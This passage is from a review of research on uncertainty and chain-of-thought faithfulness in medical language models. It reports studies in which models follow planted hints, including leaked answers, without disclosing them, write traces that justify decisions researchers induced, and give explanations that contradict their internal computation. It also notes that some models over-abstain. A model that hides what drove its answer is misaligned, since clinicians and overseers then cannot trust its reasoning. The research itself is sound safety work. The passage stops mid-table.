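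These scores compare the model's explanations with reference annotations based on the criteria, so they test correctness, not faithfulness. Suppose a model flags a note because masking has left it unusually short, then names the criterion that patients with the disease most often fail to meet. The explanation could match the reference perfectly even though that criterion did not affect the decision.

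A correct explanation can still help a doctor. In a test on 200 notes about the unseen diseases, clinicians working alone did better than ConfiDx on all four subtasks. They then entered their own diagnoses into the model and reviewed its output. A group of two experts improved by 10.7% at recognizing uncertainty and by about 26% at explaining it, while their diagnostic accuracy hardly changed. Part of the gain may have come from looking at each case a second time. Because the model received a diagnosis that was right in 162 of the 200 cases, the result does not show how well the system would work if ConfiDx made the first diagnosis.

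### Does the missing fact matter?

A missing fact creates uncertainty only if it could change the conclusion. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can identify which missing facts could do so, using 16 clinical scores with fixed rules. One is CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of two or more means high risk.

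An 80-year-old with high blood pressure already has two points, so the risk is high whether or not the patient has diabetes. A 60-year-old with high blood pressure, no heart failure and no earlier stroke has one point, so the risk is high only if the patient has diabetes. In general, a missing item leaves the answer uncertain only if the lowest possible total is below the threshold and the highest possible total reaches it.

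The researchers tested each model only on scores that it could explain correctly. With complete information, all eight models were nearly always right. When missing items left the answer open, GPT-5.2 correctly replied in 11% of cases that it could not determine the answer. Asking it to reason step by step raised this to 57%. The same request raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate only from 43% to 50% and Claude Opus 4.5's only from 57% to 60%.

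Telling the models to abstain when uncertain helped further, but some then abstained even when the known items were enough to determine the answer. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on such cases fell from 81% to 62%. The instruction seems to have made models more cautious in general, but no better at identifying the facts that matter.

A physician who read the reasoning traces found that 102 of the 125 errors came from assuming a plausible value for a missing item, such as treating unmentioned diabetes as absent. Here a trace is useful even if nobody knows how faithful it is, because a doctor can spot the assumption and check it. A short program that calculates the lowest and highest possible totals would avoid the error, but few diagnoses follow rules as simple as these.

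### Confidence when clinical facts are missing

For most diagnoses, researchers need experiments to measure how much a missing fact matters. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) did this by giving a model several versions of each clinical case. Every version contained the patient's history, and some added the physical examination, imaging or other tests. The model answered each version many times, and the share of correct answers measured how sufficient the evidence was for that model.

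Suppose a model diagnoses a case correctly 30% of the time from the history alone and 90% of the time with a scan. If it always reports 60% confidence, it is well calibrated on average across the two versions, but its confidence does not reflect how much the scan helps. Li and colleagues prove that the average squared error in confidence has two parts:

total error = error in each case's average confidence + error in how confidence changes with the evidence

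In this example, the error in the average is zero. The confidence is off by 30 percentage points in both versions, so the error from failing to follow the evidence is 0.3², or 0.09. Ordinary calibration can leave this error unchanged.

Li and colleagues trained models to predict their own success before answering. The prediction is the probability a model gives to the token for answering instead of seeking more information. On emergency records covering four abdominal diseases, training reduced Kimi K2.6's Brier score from 0.219 to 0.105. Platt scaling alone reduced it to 0.124, so much of the improvement came from correcting the overall level of confidence. But training also raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.84, which Platt scaling cannot do, so the model became better at telling sufficient evidence from insufficient evidence. It still returns only a number, so a doctor would have to add findings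 one at a time to discover which ones matter.

Models that haven't been trained to abstain seldom do so when they should. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, a 2026 study of medical questions, annotators judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 of 49 altered questions, but the model abstained on only 5 of those 38. Models also differ in when they hold back. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026), three models could each diagnose, ask for more information or hand the case to a clinician, and their choices were not unanimous in 137 of 200 cases. When the researchers gave one of the models, Qwen, selected further findings, its willingness to diagnose changed more clearly than its accuracy.

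Some tests of how models handle missing information do not remove any clinical facts. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct option in 500 exam questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Five models chose that option only 16% to 38% of the time and often picked a wrong answer with high confidence. This is a failure, but it does not show how the models respond to a missing test result. The questions still contained everything needed to answer them, so a model able to work out the right answer could reasonably reject the new option as false too.

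### When a missing test is evidence

Doctors often skip a test because they see no need for it. In intensive care, they usually reserve arterial blood gas measurements, which require a needle in an artery, for patients in respiratory distress. A missing result may therefore suggest that the patient is fairly well, and treating it simply as lost information would overstate the uncertainty. Statisticians call this informative missingness.

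Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, asked language models to predict from laboratory tests whether each of 500 coronary-care patients would die in hospital. Including which tests were missing improved a logistic regression on the same kind of data. The researchers measured the models' errors by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what happened. For a single patient, −ln(p) is 0.69 if the model gave the true outcome a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%.

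Listing missing tests as "Not measured" instead of omitting them hardly changed the results. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the log loss was 0.53 either way. Asking the model to work out what the missing tests might mean raised the loss slightly, to 0.57. Telling it that doctors may omit a test because a patient is stable reduced the loss to 0.43. The model could use this explanation when given it, but did not infer it unaided.

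Showing a model 20 past patients and their outcomes was less reliable. It greatly helped the smallest model but raised the 14-billion-parameter model's loss from 0.53 to 0.64. The largest errors mostly involved severely ill patients who survived. The examples had made the model nearly certain that such patients would die.

### When the findings conflict

Conflicting evidence may be harder for a model to recognize than missing evidence, because the results of every relevant test can be present. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) studied both with 45 invented cases of memory trouble, in which a model had to choose between Alzheimer-type dementia and depression. The cases varied in how strongly the evidence favoured one diagnosis and in whether the information was clear, missing or conflicting. Each case appeared with three versions of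 the prompt.

The small model GPT-4.1-nano was right in about 94% of the cases that had a correct answer, with an average confidence of 78%. Missing information lowered its confidence by about 5 percentage points after adjustment for the strength of the evidence, but conflicting information had almost no effect. Its main failure was in cases where the evidence moderately favoured dementia but included signs of depression. In those cases, it was right only 44% of the time, with an average confidence of 73%.

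The evidence for that failure comes from nine trials (three cases with three prompts each), so a single unusual case could account for much of it. The newer GPT-5.5 made no errors in the cases that had a correct answer. The cases with no correct answer give broader evidence that confidence responds poorly to conflict. Nazzal designed these so that the evidence favoured neither diagnosis, yet GPT-4.1-nano's average confidence was between 64% and 71%, depending on the quality of the information. Every response also included a warning that more information was needed, which a doctor who read only the confidence figure would have missed.

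Misleading findings can also have a lasting effect. In further experiments, *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* compared weak and strong versions of a finding that pointed to the wrong disease. The strong version reduced final accuracy by up to 27 percentage points more than the weak one. The models' extra belief in the wrong disease persisted even after they received all the original evidence. A model might then express little doubt, even though the record contains facts that should make it uncertain.

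### Does the expressed doubt match the model's own uncertainty?

The doubt a model expresses may not reflect how uncertain it is. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes factual calibration, which compares stated confidence with how often the model is right, from faithful calibration, which compares stated confidence with the model's internal confidence. Researchers usually estimate internal confidence from how often repeated answers agree.

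Suppose a model writes that the patient with chest pain has "almost certainly" had a heart attack, but diagnoses Takotsubo in four of ten runs. The wording is unfaithful even if the patient did have a heart attack. If the model instead reported 60% confidence, it would be faithful, but it would still be badly calibrated if the diagnoses it gave with 60% confidence were right only 30% of the time.

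Words such as "perhaps" are a poor guide to a model's internal confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They measured the average internal confidence behind each phrase on one set of questions, instead of assuming that models use the phrase as people do, and checked whether that average held for other questions. With GPT-5, the average error was 11 percentage points for new questions of the same kind and 26 for other kinds.

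Models' confidence was also similar across the different hedging phrases. For most models, the ranking of phrases by confidence was fairly consistent across tasks, but largely because it included sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan excluded those sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader could therefore learn something from whether the model hedged, but much less from whether it wrote "possibly" or "probably".

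A model's stated confidence can also be unfaithful. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the correct option, LLaMA-3's stated confidence averaged 97%, but its answer-token probability averaged 28%, close to the 25% that an even split across four options would give.

Training can bring a model's stated confidence closer to the agreement among its repeated answers. Liu and colleagues rewarded small models when the two matched, and gave extra weight to good responses for which the model had also accurately predicted how close the match would be. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and a Qwen model of the same size from 0.54 to 0.83. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with a prompt designed to improve the match. The researchers trained the small models on trivia questions, and the improvement carried over to mathematics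 and other subjects, but they did not test it on patients' records.

A model can report its confidence accurately and still give the wrong reason for its doubt. Suppose a model diagnoses a heart attack in six of ten runs and writes that it is 60% sure because there is no angiogram. The figure matches its internal confidence, but the diagnosis might vary between runs because of something else in the note, such as a mention of recent bereavement. If the diagnoses still split six to four after someone adds a clear angiogram result, the missing angiogram was probably not the source of the doubt.

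## How can one test whether the stated reasons produced the answer?

In a perturbation test, researchers change the input or the reasoning trace and check whether the answer and the stated reasons change. For example, they might add an angiogram result to see whether the model's stated uncertainty goes away. Researchers also read and alter the activity inside the model. Each kind of test can detect only some of the ways a trace misrepresents the computation, so two tests can give different results for the same trace without either being wrong. Most of the evidence on how these tests perform comes from general exam questions, not from medicine.

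### Planting a hint

Researchers can add a known influence on the model's answer and check whether its stated reasons include that influence. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. The correct option was always in the same position, such as B, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked whatever was in that position. When this led them to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The traces contained detailed justifications for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

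In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning trace mentioned it about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered every question without a hint. Young then picked a wrong option at random and asked again with a hint that pointed to it. One hint said that a Stanford professor believed this option was right, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, a third that an automatic grader expected it, and a fourth that it came from unauthorized access to the answers. A fifth listed the option in what looked like an answer key. The sixth added no text but moved the option to the top of the list. A hint counted as influential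 only if the model switched to the hinted option.

DeepSeek-R1 answered 498 questions with each of the five hints that add text, which makes 2,490 runs. It switched to the hinted answer in 1,193 of them. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, read those 1,193 traces and judged that about 892 acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer, an acknowledgement rate of 75%. The rate excludes the other 1,297 runs because the hint did not change the answer. Across all 12 models, the text hints changed 10,276 answers, and 7,161 of the traces (70%) acknowledged the hint. The rates ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

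When a model switches its answer after a hint and the trace does not mention the hint, the trace has left out a cause of the answer. The main exception is when the model would have switched anyway, since language models sometimes answer the same question differently. Moving the option to the top of the list was followed by a switch in only 186 of 5,976 runs (3%), which is a rough upper limit on how often such chance switches occur. Most hints had a much larger effect, but the hint about an earlier conversation was followed by only 650 switches, so chance could account for more than a quarter of them. In those cases, there was no effect of the hint for the trace to mention.

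An acknowledged hint proves less than an unacknowledged one, because it shows only that the model disclosed one influence. The rest of the trace may still be inaccurate, and the model may not disclose influences that nobody planted. Most influences in a patient's record are less obvious than an answer key. The professor's opinion is the hint most like the referring doctor's "?PE" in the invented case of the woman with a lung clot. Models acknowledged the professor's opinion in 54% of cases, compared with 79% for the unauthorized answers.

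The traces also mentioned the hint much more often than the final answers did. A cruder count based on keywords found the hint mentioned in about 88% of traces and 29% of final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. Clinicians who see only the answer or a summary of the trace could therefore miss an influence recorded in the full trace.

### Deciding whether a trace acknowledges the hint

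Someone, or some program, has to judge whether a trace acknowledges the hint, and the result depends heavily on the judge. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 traces in three ways. A keyword search put the acknowledgement rate at 74%. Adding a panel of three language models, which reviewed the traces that the keywords missed, raised it to 83%. Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, put it at 70%. The overall figures hide much larger differences between hints:

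| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged: keywords and panel | Acknowledged: Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97% | 54% |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 69% | 36% |
| Answer key in the question's data | 1,531 | 60% | 70% |
| Automatic grader | 2,829 | 81% | 78% |
| Unauthorized access to answers | 3,232 | 88% | 79% |

The keyword search accepts any mention of the hint, such as "the professor suggested C", whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the answer depended on it. A trace could therefore pass the keyword search by mentioning the professor's view, even if it then presented the answer as the result of an independent check and argued for C on other grounds. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the keywords and panel accepted 883 traces that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, and the reverse happened only twice.

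The choice of judge can also change which model looks most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the keywords and panel, at 99%, and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, at 68%. Young compared the judges with each other but not with human readers, so the study does not show which judge is most accurate. Because the results depend on the judge, it is unsafe to compare rates from studies that used different ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the experiment by Chen and colleagues and 75% in *Lie to Me*, partly because the judges differed, and partly because the hints in *Lie to Me* were more explicit and the model may have changed between the studies.

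### Cutting or corrupting the trace

Researchers use planted hints to test what the trace leaves out, but to test whether the trace contributes to the answer, they keep the question the same and change the trace. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced four ways of doing this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* and applied them to a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

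They first cut the trace off after each sentence and made the model answer, as Datta and colleagues later did. On algebra problems, the model's answer with the full trace differed from its answer with no trace more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, the two answers differed less than 10% of the time, so the model had mostly settled on its answer before writing anything. On a set of logic questions, cutting the trace changed the answer more often than on any other set except algebra, even though writing the trace had improved accuracy by only one percentage point.

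The researchers also inserted mistakes into the traces. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. A language model changed the 24% in the trace to 20%, and the original model then continued from the altered sentence. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%, so the mistake had clearly changed its answer. Across the eight sets, inserted mistakes changed answers most often in the sets where cutting the trace had also done so.

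The remaining two changes test whether a trace helps for reasons other than its content. Replacing the whole trace with rows of dots gave the model the same amount of extra text to process, but accuracy did not improve. Rewording the trace left accuracy about the same, so the original wording probably did not encode useful information beyond its plain meaning.

If cutting or corrupting the trace changes the answer, the model was using the trace, but the trace may still be unfaithful. In the invented case, "?PE" might lead the model to write an argument based on the calf and the pulse, and that argument might then raise its estimate. The trace would pass the test even though it never mentions "?PE".

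An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the trace or filled the gap from its own knowledge, or the missing step may have been redundant. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that removing one step at a time does not distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information elsewhere in the trace. If one sentence cites a fever and another a raised white-cell count, a model may still conclude "infection" when either sentence is removed, but not when both are. Models can also correct an error without saying so. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that gives the long side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13. In that case the written steps do not lead to the answer, though the reader can see that something is wrong.

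### Removing one fact at a time

Both of these tests check one possible influence on the answer, either a planted hint or a particular sentence. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) introduces a broader test that measures how much each relevant fact in a question influences the answer and compares this with how often the model's explanations cite that fact.

A language model first lists the separate concepts in the question, such as the patient's age, symptoms and vital signs. It then writes new versions of the question, each with one concept removed or changed. The model under test answers every version 50 times. The effect of a concept is the difference between the answers to the edited question and the original, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and averaged over the edited versions:

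effect = Σ P(answer | edited) × ln [P(answer | edited) / P(answer | original)]

The sum runs over all possible answers, and the effect is zero if the edit leaves their probabilities unchanged. In the invented case, the model gives an embolism a 70% probability with "?PE" in the letter and 15% without it. The effect of "?PE" is 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.70) + 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.30), or 0.65. If removing the swollen calf lowered the estimate only from 70% to 65%, the effect of the swollen calf would be 0.006.

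The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cite each concept as an influence. It is 1 if the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects and negative if they mostly cite those with the least effect. A model that always cited the calf and never "?PE" would score close to −1. Fifty answers per version give only rough estimates for a single question, so Matton and colleagues used a statistical model that pools information across similar concepts and questions.

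They applied the method to 30 patient cases from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. They only removed concepts from these cases, because it is hard to judge how much a small change to a clinical value matters.

| Model | Faithfulness score | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

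The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, all of which are now old. But the scores are well below 1, so the explanations were at best a partial guide to what influenced the answers.

One question asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, calls herself fat, and refuses fluids and meals. The concept with the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers was her mental state on arrival (alert and oriented), with an effect of 0.32, but the model's explanations never cited it. They almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10. Claude's score for this question was −0.27. GPT-4o scored 0.13, but these three concepts had effects of only 0.02 to 0.04 on its answers, so their order may be mostly noise.

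The method can uncover influences that researchers did not deliberately introduce. One question from a set about social stereotypes asks whether a rich man or a low-income man is incompetent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o declined to choose and explained that the description was ambiguous. When Matton and colleagues removed the references to the men's wealth, both models often picked one of them, although the description was no clearer. The references to wealth had apparently triggered behavior learned in safety training, and the explanations did not disclose this.

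A language model writes the edited questions and sometimes makes errors. The method also works less well when facts are correlated. If heart rate and blood pressure both point to shock, removing one may change little because the other remains. Like the erasure test in *TRIAGE*, the method changes the input and not the trace, so even a high score cannot show that the model used its explanation.

### Making the model forget a step

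Deleting a sentence from a trace, such as one about recent surgery raising the risk of clots, leaves that knowledge in the model. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore remove the knowledge from the model itself in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*.

In one test, researchers split a trace into sentences and, for each one, briefly retrain a copy of the model to make it less likely to write that sentence. The retraining changes only the parts of the network that seem to store facts. Each copy then answers the question without writing a trace. If forgetting any one sentence changes the answer, the trace counts as faithful. To check for general damage, the researchers also ask the copies unrelated questions. About 95% or more of those answers stayed the same, and scores on a general exam hardly changed.

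This test classified 22% to 71% of traces as faithful across four small models and four sets of questions. A test that inserts a mistake in the trace instead classified 16% to 65% as faithful. Forgetting a sentence gave the higher figure in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. This suggests that tests that change only the text can miss knowledge the model uses.

Tutek and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because an unchanged answer does not prove that the trace was unfaithful. The retraining may have failed, or the model may have had a second valid route to the answer. A changed answer shows that the model relies on the knowledge in a sentence, but not that writing the sentence played any part, because the copies answer without a trace. The test also covers only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a trace, so it excludes the cases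 where reasoning changed the answer.

The researchers also had people rate how strongly each step supported the answer. These ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the measured effect of making the model forget the step. This directly supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that readers cannot judge faithfulness from the text.

### Looking inside the model

A probe is a classifier, like the one Boppana and colleagues trained, that predicts a model's answer from its internal activity. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* uses an especially simple probe. The researchers record the activity at the last point before the trace begins. They average it separately over the questions the model goes on to answer "yes" and those it answers "no", then subtract the "no" average from the "yes" average. The result is a direction in the space of possible activity. The more closely the activity for a new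 question lines up with that direction, the more likely the model is to answer "yes".

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Why2Speak* (2026) adds that a probe applied after the trace may only pick up what the model has just written. In its experiment, a probe for the model's decision had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three quarters of the trace, about the same as a prediction from the text alone, and 0.98 at the end. The high final figure is therefore not evidence that the stated reason existed before the model wrote it.

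Probes can also provide evidence that a trace is faithful. Boppana and colleagues found that models backtracked or appeared to have a sudden realization almost exclusively in traces where probes showed a large shift in the answer the model was heading for. These moments therefore usually accompanied real uncertainty. It was less clear whether the words appeared at the same time as the shift.

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change its internal activity. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied models deciding whether to use a software tool. A probe of the models' internal activity could often predict the decision before the trace began. Pushing this activity toward the opposite decision changed the models' behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. When the decision changed, the trace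 often gave reasons for the new one. A trace that fluently justifies whichever decision researchers induce is poor evidence of how the model decided, even though a model can hardly be expected to report that someone altered its activity.

Attribution graphs trace the computation in more detail. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a substitute for parts of the network. The substitute consists of 30 million features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. For a given prompt, the graph shows which features strengthen which others on the way to the answer. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers checked it on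 the original model. When they replaced the activity for Texas with that for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

In one medical case, the model had to suggest one further symptom to ask about in a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen and mildly abnormal liver tests. It suggested visual disturbances. The model's internal features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can disturb vision, were active although the model had not written the word. Suppressing these features changed the suggestion. The model had in effect made a provisional diagnosis without stating it, and a doctor who saw only the suggestion would have had to guess the reason for it.

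The method can also produce evidence that contradicts a model's explanation. Barez and colleagues cite two examples. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using stored patterns for sums of roughly that size, but when asked how, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. Given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4, the model worked backwards from 4 and made up an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to it, but its written derivation ran forwards, as if it had calculated the 0.8.

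These cases are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts covered only a small part of the computation. The cases show that such mismatches occur, but not how often.

### Is a trace unfaithful if it omits the hint?

Barez and colleagues argue from this evidence that a chain of thought alone does not explain a model's answer. For them, a faithful trace has to meet four conditions:

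- The steps matter to the conclusion, so that replacing one with its opposite would change it.
- The conclusion depends on the stated reasoning and not on some other factor.
- The trace discloses every critical cause.
- The reasoning follows sound standards, such as logic.

They worry that people rely on traces without testing them, though they do not expect a trace to report every internal calculation. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods. In 22% of them, and in 14 of the 35 medical papers, the main claims depended on treating the trace as an account of the model's computation.

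In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) respond to an earlier version of this argument, objecting that planted-hint tests treat incomplete traces as unfaithful. A short text must omit most of a large computation, and a trace that leaves out the hint may still describe the rest of the reasoning correctly. They support this with three experiments, mostly on small models.

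Researchers in one study found that traces that had failed a planted-hint test often passed other tests. Replacing the trace with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. Using the method of Tutek and colleagues, they found that at least half of the eligible traces from one Llama model contained a step the model relied on.

In the second, they sampled each question 128 times and calculated the chance that at least one of several traces would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance approached 90% for 16 traces from Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. With two less conspicuous hints, extra traces made little difference. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness that a longer report would correct. But if only 13% of traces mentioned the hint, the chance of finding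 at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. A doctor usually reads one trace, and at that rate about seven out of eight traces would omit the hint.

The third experiment is the most informative. It uses causal mediation analysis, which divides a hint's effect into a part that goes straight to the answer and a part that goes through the trace:

direct effect = P(hinted answer | hint, original trace) − P(hinted answer | no hint, original trace)

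indirect effect = P(hinted answer | no hint, trace written with hint) − P(hinted answer | no hint, original trace)

Suppose a model gives an answer a 10% probability with the original question and trace. Adding a hint that suggests this answer, but keeping the old trace, raises the probability to 30%, a direct effect of 20 percentage points. Removing the hint and substituting the trace the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability from 10% to 45%, so the hint has an indirect effect of 35 points through the trace.

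Zaman and Srivastava restricted this analysis to traces that did not mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero in every combination of small model and question set, so those traces helped produce the answer rather than being added after the model had decided. When the hint was an answer key in the question's data, the direct effect was generally larger, and for the reasoning model Qwen3-32B the trace counteracted the hint.

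The language model used to detect mentions was unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The results of the first experiment held when it was repeated using only traces that contained none of the hint's words.

The mediation results show that a trace can influence the answer even when it omits the hint, but they don't show that such a trace is a good explanation. An argument about the calf that was prompted by "?PE" may well have produced the 70%, but it would still mislead a colleague about the next patient. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous. Both sides consider traces useful and want other tests alongside them. They differ mainly over whether to call a trace unfaithful when it leaves out a decisive cause. Either way, the omission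 matters to a doctor who has to predict the model's next answer.

It helps to separate three failures, which call for different tests. The invented case can illustrate all of them:

| Failure | What happens | Tests that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The trace is incomplete | "?PE" leads the model to an argument about the calf and pulse, which raises its estimate, but the trace omits "?PE" | Planting a hint; removing "?PE" and running the model again |
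| The trace plays no causal part | The model goes straight from "?PE" to 70% and would do so whatever it wrote | Cutting or corrupting the trace; mediation analysis |
| The trace misstates the cause | The trace says that the estimate rests on the calf and that the referral letter made no difference | Comparing each fact's measured effect with the stated reasons; inspecting internal activity |

A single trace can fail in more than one way. An incomplete trace may still be useful once the doctor knows what is missing. A trace that played no part in producing the model's estimate may contain sound medical reasoning, which the doctor can check like any other argument, but editing the trace will not change the estimate. A trace that misstates the cause of the estimate is the most dangerous, because it draws the doctor's attention away from the real cause.

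Researchers have hardly begun to apply the internal tests to medicine. In their October 2026 review, Jiang and colleagues found no clinical study that had altered a model's internal representations to test whether they mediated an effect on the answer, or that had measured the gap between a model's internal and written reasoning. One reviewer screened the sources and kept no complete search log, so the review may have missed some studies. Lindsey and colleagues came close with the case of a pregnant patient, but it was a single written case in a general study of one model.

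## What have faithfulness tests found in medical models?

Medical researchers have mostly tested faithfulness by changing a question or a trace and checking whether the answer changes. In these tests, removing a fact that an explanation cites usually leaves the answer the same, and models often follow a misleading hint without mentioning it in their final answers. Evidence is mixed on whether the trace itself influences the answer. Nearly all the tests use multiple-choice exam questions or short questions about images, and some of the results have simpler explanations than unfaithful reasoning.

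### Do the cited facts matter to the answer?

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 questions from MedQA, the licensing questions that Matton and colleagues also used. Each model answered a question and gave up to five reasons, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. On average, only 10% to 12% of these removals changed the answer.

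A question often contains the same evidence twice, so this low figure does not show that the models ignored the facts they cited. One case describes a six-month-old boy with silver hair, repeated infections and abnormal white blood cells, which together point to Chédiak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. The researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said that bacterial infections had put the boy in hospital several times. Even a model that relied heavily on the infections could therefore have kept its answer. Like the method of Matton and colleagues, the test also does not alter the trace, so it cannot show whether the model used the reasons it wrote.

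In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, removing cited facts lowered accuracy in all three models, from 92% to 90% for ChatGPT-5, 89% to 84% for Gemini and 86% to 78% for Claude, so on balance the cited facts helped. (The study's text gives Claude's fall as one point, but the eight points in its results table match the other figures.) Afolabi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that removing facts improved answers more often than it harmed them. When ChatGPT-5's original answer was wrong, 31% of removals corrected it, and when the answer was right, 5% of removals made it wrong. But ChatGPT-5 had only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones, so, averaged over the removals, about 2.5 questions went from wrong to right and 4.6 from right to wrong.

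Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on 150 MedQA questions with six models, five of them open. Each model listed the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. Removing a concept changed the answer 23% of the time overall, 21% when the model's original answer was right and 40% when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that correct answers often come from shortcuts, with plausible clinical reasons added afterwards.

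Unstable answers could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model is unsure and picks option A in 60% of runs and option B in 40%. Two runs on the same question would disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so removing an irrelevant concept would appear to change the answer almost half the time. If the model picked A in 95% of runs, this would happen less than 10% of the time. Models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so the explanations for those answers would look more faithful even if none of the cited concepts had any influence.

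The study's data fit this explanation. The less consistently a model answered a question over ten runs, the more often removing a concept changed its answer (a rank correlation of −0.47). The study doesn't report how often answers change when nothing is removed, which is needed to separate the two explanations. In one example, GPT-4o-mini cites DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, as a reason for its answer about a newborn with a heart defect and a cleft palate. The case as printed never names the syndrome, so there was nothing to remove. The study still counts the syndrome as a real influence because the answer changed after its supposed removal, but the change probably had some other cause.

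Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 9% of the concepts they cited. Even the concepts that a single model cited overlapped by only 3% to 14% from run to run. Much of the difference between models may therefore come from how they word and select their reasons, and need not mean that they reached the same answer by different routes.

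### Changing a clinical fact

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) changed facts instead of removing them. The study tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. Eleven were open models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters, including four trained on medical text and two trained to reason. The other three were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

In the main test, the researchers changed the patient's age or sex, reversed the severity of a condition, or negated a finding, so that "reports fever" became "does not report fever". They then checked whether the new trace mentioned the change and whether the answer was different. In one example, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to one about the chronic form. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a trace about the acute form and gave the same answer as before.

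They had saved traces only from the 11 open models, which produced these results over 10,615 edits:

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
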